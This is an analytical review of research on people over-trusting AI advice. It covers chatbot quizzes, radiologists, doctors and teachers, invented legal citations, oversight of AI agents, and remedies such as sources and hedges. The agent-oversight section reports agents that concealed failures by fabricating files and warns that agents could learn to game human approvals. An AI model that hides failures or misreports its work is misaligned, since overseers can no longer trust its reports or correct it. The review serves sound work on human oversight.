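Whether participants were sensible to follow the AI's advice depends on what they could know. They didn't know which model they were using, got no feedback on their answers, and had probably had many good answers from chatbots before. People have good reason to trust tools that are usually right, and these questions were designed to defeat the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue instead that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

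Suppose someone is 30% sure of their own answer and expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time. Without payment, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so giving the chatbot's answer is better than saying "I don't know". It is still better when a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10, because the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 cents. This person would also be about 80% confident, close to the average of 75.9 in Study 2. Much of the participants' behavior is therefore sensible given a mistaken but understandable view of the chatbot.

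The effect of payment is harder to explain this way. Paying people doesn't change a chatbot's accuracy, so those who were sure it was the better source should have used it as much as before. Instead, participants used it less and did better when they were paid. At least some of them must have had doubts, or knowledge of their own, that they hadn't bothered to act on when nothing was at stake. Not bothering can be sensible. By the shopkeeper's inequality, checking isn't worthwhile if a wrong answer causes no loss (L = 0), and unpaid participants had nothing to lose except perhaps a little pride.

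This defence is weaker for Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because people can check the price of a bat and a ball themselves but can't work out the colour of a film costume. The participants in the third experiment who received feedback could also discover that the chatbot was often wrong, yet they followed 58% of its wrong answers. Seven puzzles may have been too few for them to learn this. With access to the chatbot, they solved 63% of the puzzles, about the same as they solved alone. They gained as much from its right answers as they lost from its wrong ones, many of which they could have caught with a little arithmetic.

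Neither set of experiments can show how many wrong answers people accept in everyday life, because the researchers controlled how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong about half the time in one set and nearly always in the other. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, that might be no loss, because they would have good answers to give instead. People using chatbots for their own purposes may also care more about the answer than participants earning a few cents, and they can come back to it the next day.

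The experiments are better evidence about what happens once an AI has given a wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to have access to AI or not, so the wrong answers and extra confidence were effects of that access, not of the kind of person who uses chatbots. The effects also appeared in people who had no gauges or joystick to attend to, so competition for attention can't be the only reason people stop checking. Effort explains part of the rest, since payment helped in all three of Marcoccia and colleagues' tests. But the payments were small, and it is unknown whether a larger sum or a risk to someone's reputation would restore more of the checking.

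## Whether professionals and supervisors catch the errors

Doctors, teachers and lawyers have more reason to check an AI's answer than someone earning 20 cents a puzzle. A mistake can harm a patient or damage a career, and their training should make errors easier to spot. If low stakes and lack of knowledge caused most overreliance, these professionals should catch most of an AI's mistakes.

### Wrong suggestions about medical images

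*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious they looked, with help from a supposed AI system. The system suggested the right category for the first 10 mammograms and the wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
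|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. Each experience group also misrated about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, so the radiologists weren't simply copying the AI.

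Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high, a mistake more likely to lead to unnecessary tests than to a missed cancer. Nobody read the mammograms without the system, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so the experiment can't show how many the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below that baseline.

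Other radiologists missed cancers when an AI failed to mark them. In an experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed them. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. In the flight simulations, people with an automated aid similarly missed events it didn't announce, probably because they hadn't looked at the gauges.

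Experience also seems to help eye doctors catch an AI's errors. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, trainees judged 66.5% of images correctly when a simulated AI was right and 41.5% when it was wrong. For experts, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### What a 7% error rate leaves out

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) first asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI help. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with a working AI's estimates on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

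The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But of the 560 estimates they made with the AI, 38 crossed from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, in line with wrong advice, and 29 crossed the other way, in line with right advice. Both can happen because moving partway toward another reasonable estimate tends to reduce average error, but even a small move in the wrong direction can change a decision near the threshold.

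The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This rate understates how often experts gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong, because the 560 estimates also include cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong.

The AI may not have caused all 38 mistakes. People don't give exactly the same estimate twice, and some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on their second attempt anyway. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment can't show how many. Practice could also explain part of the improvement in average error.

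Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Right answers became wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with it and 19 without. Experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when short of time. The comparison of errors is based on few cases, but a hospital that adopts AI to get through more patients should not assume its doctors will check as well as before.

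### Doctors with a chatbot

LLM errors can mislead even doctors who know that LLMs make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on the abilities of LLMs and how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

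Doctors with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received three flawed recommendations and three good ones. The loss on the flawed ones was therefore probably about twice the overall gap, or 29 percentage points. The training wasn't enough to prevent this loss. It may still have prevented some mistakes, but the trial had no untrained group to compare against. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

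Doctors can also gain too little from a chatbot that is usually right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such research. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, and others may never have received it. The doctors wrote their own prompts, while the researchers wrote the ones for GPT-4's solo attempt, which could explain why some doctors got worse advice.

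Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and adds that the benefits may be larger when doctors also receive AI training or when the AI is part of a collaborative process. The training in Pakistan may therefore have helped the doctors use good advice even though it left them vulnerable to bad advice.

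### Suggestions that leave no trace in the notes

A large trial in ordinary hospitals found no sign that doctors had copied an AI's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the others, and it did no better than chance. They also found no measurable differences in the recorded diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

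Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content, but the study design made copying difficult. The researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying into the notes, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Many notes were also blank in places, which left less to compare.

The specialists' feedback suggests that the reports influenced some of them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 considered the chatbot useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. They might have valued suggestions that confirmed what they already thought. But a specialist could adopt a wrong diagnosis for one patient and a right one for another without changing the overall pattern of the notes.

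The trial didn't include planted errors, so it can't show how many mistakes the specialists would have caught. It's better evidence that the chatbot saved time. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used it on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't.

### Teachers who could count the right answers

Experts can miss an error even when finding it takes only simple counting. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list stating which of its five answers were correct. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and the rest saw a version with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an algorithm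 had. Each teacher then graded the exercise themselves.

| Original grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too low (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too high (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the original grade was too harsh, teachers were further from the fair grade if they thought an algorithm had given it. Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Whether teachers thought an algorithm had given the grade made no measurable difference when it was too generous.

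The errors that remained under either label mattered more than the label itself. The original grade was always three points off, and the teachers' grades were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Deference may not explain all of this error. Some teachers commented that they consider a student's illness or family circumstances when grading, and there was no comparison group that graded the exercise without first seeing the 5.

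Goulas and colleagues suggest that harsh grades made the algorithm seem more competent, which discouraged teachers from correcting it. This explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, whether the grade was harsh or generous.

Reviewers did better in a University of Michigan trial, where teaching assistants could use an AI's suggestions when giving feedback on economics essays. The university's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that the assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments and corrected 12%. These figures don't show whether the assistants corrected the right judgments. But the 354 students wrote better revisions after AI-assisted feedback than after feedback from people alone, so the assistants at least got something useful from the AI.

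### When a person and an AI do better together

Organisations that assign someone to check an AI usually hope the two will do better together than either would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

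When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

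Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A bird expert can see when the AI has mistaken one sparrow for another, but someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling the AI and will often do so when it's right.

Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between options, but not when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The finding about creative tasks is less certain because only about a tenth of the results came from them.

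The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most involved older AI systems. If the pattern still holds, human checking will become less useful for a growing number of tasks as AI improves. Where an AI is already more accurate than its supervisor, a supervisor who overrules it freely will introduce more errors than they catch.

This comparison is demanding because a hospital may not intend to let an AI work alone. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

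The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with the AI. Besides offering a second opinion, the AI helped decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made the system wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. An AI that errs less often can mislead radiologists on some mammograms and still help them find more cancers overall.

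### Invented cases in court

A lawyer can check whether a case exists by looking it up, but some don't. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and in March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a document citing six cases ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cases.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. When the judge demanded copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and criticised them for standing by cases that others had already questioned.

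A search would have taken little effort compared with the possible loss, so by the shopkeeper's inequality it was well worth doing. Schwartz said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. Someone who believes an answer can't be wrong sees no benefit in checking it, however high the stakes.

An invented case can also get past a judge. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge issued an order relying on two cases that didn't exist. An appeals court threw out the order in 2025 and suspected that a lawyer had used generative AI.

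Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025, which shows that the problem continued long after *Mata* made headlines. But the database includes only inventions that someone caught, so it can't show what share courts miss.

### The ironies of automation

Checking takes skill, and people may lose that skill if a machine does the work. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. Taking over when something has gone wrong also demands more skill than routine operation, yet operators now get less practice.

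Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned their skills by doing the work manually, and that later generations might not have that chance. In their review of medical education, Liu and colleagues call the loss of existing skills "deskilling" and the failure to develop them "never-skilling".

Some of the most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI. Once they were using AI routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

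That is a drop of about a fifth, but Sánchez cautions that a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients whose doctors have AI may still be better off. Deskilling would matter most when the AI is unavailable, or when it misses a growth that the doctor would once have noticed.

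The evidence for never-skilling is weaker. Liu and colleagues cite a correlation between heavy reliance on AI and poorer critical thinking, particularly among trainees. The correlation might mean that AI use hinders learning, or that trainees who struggle use AI more.

### Supervising an agent

AI agents make checking harder because they carry out many steps, such as editing files or sending emails, with little human direction. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will finish the task without an error only about 61% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). A supervisor who catches and fixes 60% of the errors raises this to about 82%, but must check all 50 steps.

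Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, identify three main oversight practices: auditing the agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. An audit can find a mistake in a report before anyone reads it, but it comes too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause a $1,000 loss, and reading a request carefully takes $2 worth of time and catches 60% of the harmful ones. Each check prevents an average loss of only 60 cents, so it makes sense to approve these requests unread. If the possible loss were $100,000, each check would prevent an average loss of $60 and be well worth the time. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve the dangerous one just as quickly.

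In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue" and apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each action is safe, and agents produce plans and records faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", since users also lose the skill and overview they need to step in as they do less of the work themselves.

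*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Mitchell et al., 2026) describes experienced software developers who used shortcuts when overseeing AI agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often sound, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a problem.

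An agent's account of its work may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary would miss these failures.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents to earn more of them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve. Approvals from tired supervisors would then make the next generation of agents harder to supervise. This is plausible, since LLMs already learn from people's ratings, but they don't demonstrate that it happens.

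Mitchell and colleagues argue against the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second argument is weaker, because some changes could make supervision easier, for instance if agents made fewer mistakes or reported them more reliably.

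Much of their evidence also comes from people who use AI to write, diagnose or program, and from developers who report that their own attention fades. It supports the claim that relying on AI can weaken the skills a supervisor needs. It's less clear that supervising an agent weakens those skills, particularly for someone who still does similar work by hand.

Some organisations are cutting back on human review anyway. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey by the software company JumpCloud in which the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions in advance fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let AI take such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells tools for controlling access to company systems, so it stands to gain from alarm about these figures. Removing reviewers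 may make little difference to safety if they approve everything, but it could do serious harm if they were catching even some of the errors in high-risk actions.

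## Which remedies reduce overreliance

Organisations that keep human reviewers can try to help them catch more errors, and chatbot makers can do the same for their users. A good remedy leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

How many right answers people can reject before a remedy does more harm than good depends on the system's accuracy and the stakes. An LLM that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for each wrong one. Suppose rejecting a right answer did as much harm as accepting a wrong one. If a remedy made people reject one more of every 100 right answers, it would have to make them reject 19 more of every 100 wrong answers to break even. For the shopkeeper, accepting a wrong answer costs $1,000 and rejecting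 any answer costs only the bookkeeper's $60, so the break-even figure is about 1.2 instead of 19.

### Explanations

An explanation could help people spot an AI's error by giving them reasoning to examine. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested this by asking people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

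On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. Explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. They tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and test questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people with explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

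Bansal and colleagues also tried a system that gave reasons for its second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but those who doubted its answer still had to find a better one, and overall accuracy did not improve.

Checking an argument about a difficult test question can take as much work as answering the question. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reasoned that explanations should help only when they make checking easier. They had people solve mazes with four possible exits, helped by an AI that suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. One group saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, another read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), and a third saw only the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, its route went through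 a wall.

In the largest mazes, the highlighted route reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, where people had less to gain from it. Written directions worked no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong exit. A bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent also reduced overreliance. Payment seems to have had the same effect in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues.

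These results fit the shopkeeper's inequality, in which checking becomes worthwhile when it takes little enough effort (c). But in the maze explanations, every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. LLM explanations usually lack such a clear sign of error, because an LLM can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

### Sources and visible contradictions

A link to a source can make an LLM's answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of the responses were wrong. Each response included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

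| Response included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a good remedy should. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants were unusually ready to believe the wrong answers.

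The best choice also depends on how often the LLM is right. If people agreed at the same rates with an LLM that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Sources alone do better than explanations alone only when the LLM's accuracy is below about 75%. An explanation that makes people more trusting can therefore help them on balance if the LLM is usually right, even though it also makes them more likely to accept the LLM's errors.

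Links to sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who did could find evidence against the LLM, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected its answer when it conflicted with the sources. But links also made people more confident in their final answers when the LLM was wrong. When the LLM gave no explanation, their confidence on these questions rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The links in this experiment were all real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. Worse links, like many of Gemini's in the European Broadcasting Union's tests, would probably help less.

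Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the LLM wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it didn't. With only three contradictory explanations, the gap may partly reflect the particular questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight such contradictions. This might catch more errors than relying on readers to notice the contradictions, but it can't help when the explanation for a wrong answer is consistent.

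### Hedges and confidence labels

An LLM can also warn people by hedging its answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 404 people were asked eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right for four of the questions. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could search the web.

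| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer | Wish to use the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not applicable |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. The AI was right exactly half the time, so rejecting right and wrong answers equally would not have changed people's accuracy. They must therefore have rejected mostly wrong ones. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

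The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to look for evidence. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They were about equally accurate on both kinds, so the hedges may have made them more careful in general. With an AI that is nearly always right, random hedges would mostly waste people's time.

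The first-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, which could discourage a company from adding them. Even with these hedges, people did no better than the group without AI, who did their own searches and spent less time on each question.

An answer's opening words greatly affect how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the rates the paper lists are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. A phrase that cuts reliance to 4% would also make people discard nearly every right answer it accompanied. The drop was much smaller in the medical experiment, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

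Developers can show confidence separately from the answer instead. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on their group, people saw a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, icons for sources, icons combined with confident or cautious wording, or no indicator. The researchers set any confidence level to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

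On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the confidence indicator, which was unrelated to the truth, affected their ratings about as much as the truth did. The effect of a low-confidence indicator did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. The rating differences were small, and people were rating a screenshot. The experiment did not measure whether they would have acted on the answers.

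A signal that doesn't track errors can do harm by leading people to check the wrong answers. Suppose the shopkeeper's LLM is right 95% of the time and randomly marks half of its answers "low confidence". Checking only those answers costs an average of $45 a question, compared with $40 for checking everything. By contrast, matched wording helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' analysis judge which answers to believe.

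Even an accurate percentage can mislead someone who misunderstands it. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people. Some took confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person, who thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads "85% sure" this way may check less than they would without the number.

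After people learned whether the chatbot had been right, the type of indicator no longer made a measurable difference to their trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.4 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.5 after a right one, and it fell most after confident errors. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But caution has a drawback, since players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game also won less after an AI had shown low confidence in several right answers.

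### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves before they accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions. In the first, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

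The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table compares the three forcing designs with designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The figures for meals where the AI was right are estimates calculated from the other published averages.

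| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found it when the AI was right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think reduced the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that they followed from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. It also seems to have made them miss some right answers, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same rates would have lowered overall accuracy by about four percentage points. This estimate is rough, and the apparent loss of right answers could be due to chance. But the estimate suggests that forcing people to think makes most sense where an AI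 is often wrong or its errors are especially serious.

People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

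Asking users for their own answer first works poorly when they don't have one, and chatbot users often don't. It also interrupts people who are using an LLM to write. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tested most remedies on decisions with right and wrong options, and have given less attention to work that people need to do without interruption.

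Software could limit the interruptions by stepping in only when someone seems to be overrelying. Liu and colleagues linked overreliance to habits such as copying whole sections of a chatbot's reply, and they propose using such behaviour as a trigger. For example, a word processor could ask a writer who had just pasted three paragraphs to check the dates in them. The idea needs testing, because someone who copies a whole section may have read it carefully first.

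### Notices, training and clarifying questions

A general notice that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but it is the same for every answer, so at best it can make people more careful overall, as the random hedges seem to have done. Ibrahim and colleagues list disclaimers among ways to slow users down, but in the closest evidence, Skitka's flight simulations, reminders to verify the automated aid's advice made no clear difference.

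Training has done a little better. In the same simulations, students who learned about automation errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events. Wrong recommendations still misled the doctors in Pakistan after their training on LLMs, though the training may have prevented some errors.

The content of training probably matters more than its length. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving people plain summaries of what a model does well and badly, since most users can't interpret a benchmark score of 85%. Practice with feedback might also help, because participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues relied less on a bad adviser once they learned the right answers.

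Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that clarifying questions an LLM asks before answering can make people check less. They gave 180 people everyday tasks with strict requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Two of the three responses each person saw broke one requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks. For half of the participants, the LLM first asked two questions about their preferences.

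People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% for people who hadn't. They also accepted 76% of the correct responses, compared with 61%. They read each response for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the other group, and were more satisfied with the assistant.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the questions let the LLM match its response to what people wanted. But people also overlooked more broken requirements, which the better match doesn't explain. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of responses with an error in a part of the task the LLM had asked about, compared with 43% of responses with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues had suspected that people who feel understood see less need to check the answer. The questions are still useful for finding out what someone wants, but the user needs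 to check the result against the original requirements.

### Independent checks

Checks outside the model, such as running code or testing a mathematical proof step by step, don't depend on how convincing the answer sounds. Where no such check exists, a user can ask a second LLM the same question, though this helps less when the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two LLMs each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions. If the second model tends to fail where the first does, both might be wrong on 60.

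| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models agree | 820 | 920 |
| Wrong answers among those | 10 (1.2%) | 60 (6.5%) |
| First model's errors revealed by disagreement | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

If the two models' errors were independent, the shopkeeper could safely accept the answers on which both agreed, because a further $20 check would prevent an average loss of only about $7. If the models shared errors, the check would prevent an average loss of about $39 and would be worth the $20. The shopkeeper can't tell which situation applies just by seeing that the models agree, and their agreement may make a wrong answer more convincing.

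Checking one chatbot's answer against another's is a weak remedy because LLMs can share errors. Developers train them on much of the same text, and models whose training data ends before an event may be out of date in the same way. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini all named Francis as pope after his death, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake. Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, it answered that it was.

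Other checks can fail in the same way. If an LLM misunderstands what a program should do, it may write both the program and its tests based on that misunderstanding, and the program will pass. Two websites may agree because one copied the other. A person's judgment can also stop being independent if they see the AI's answer before forming their own view. The best check is therefore one that would go wrong for different reasons than the AI's answer would, such as a test written by the customer or the official text of a tax rule.

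### Measuring reliance before release

A developer who tests only a model's accuracy can miss a change in how often users catch its errors. Suppose a new model gives 40 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 50, but explains them so well that users catch 20% of them instead of 50%. Users will then accept 32 wrong answers per 1,000, up from 25, even though the new model is more accurate.

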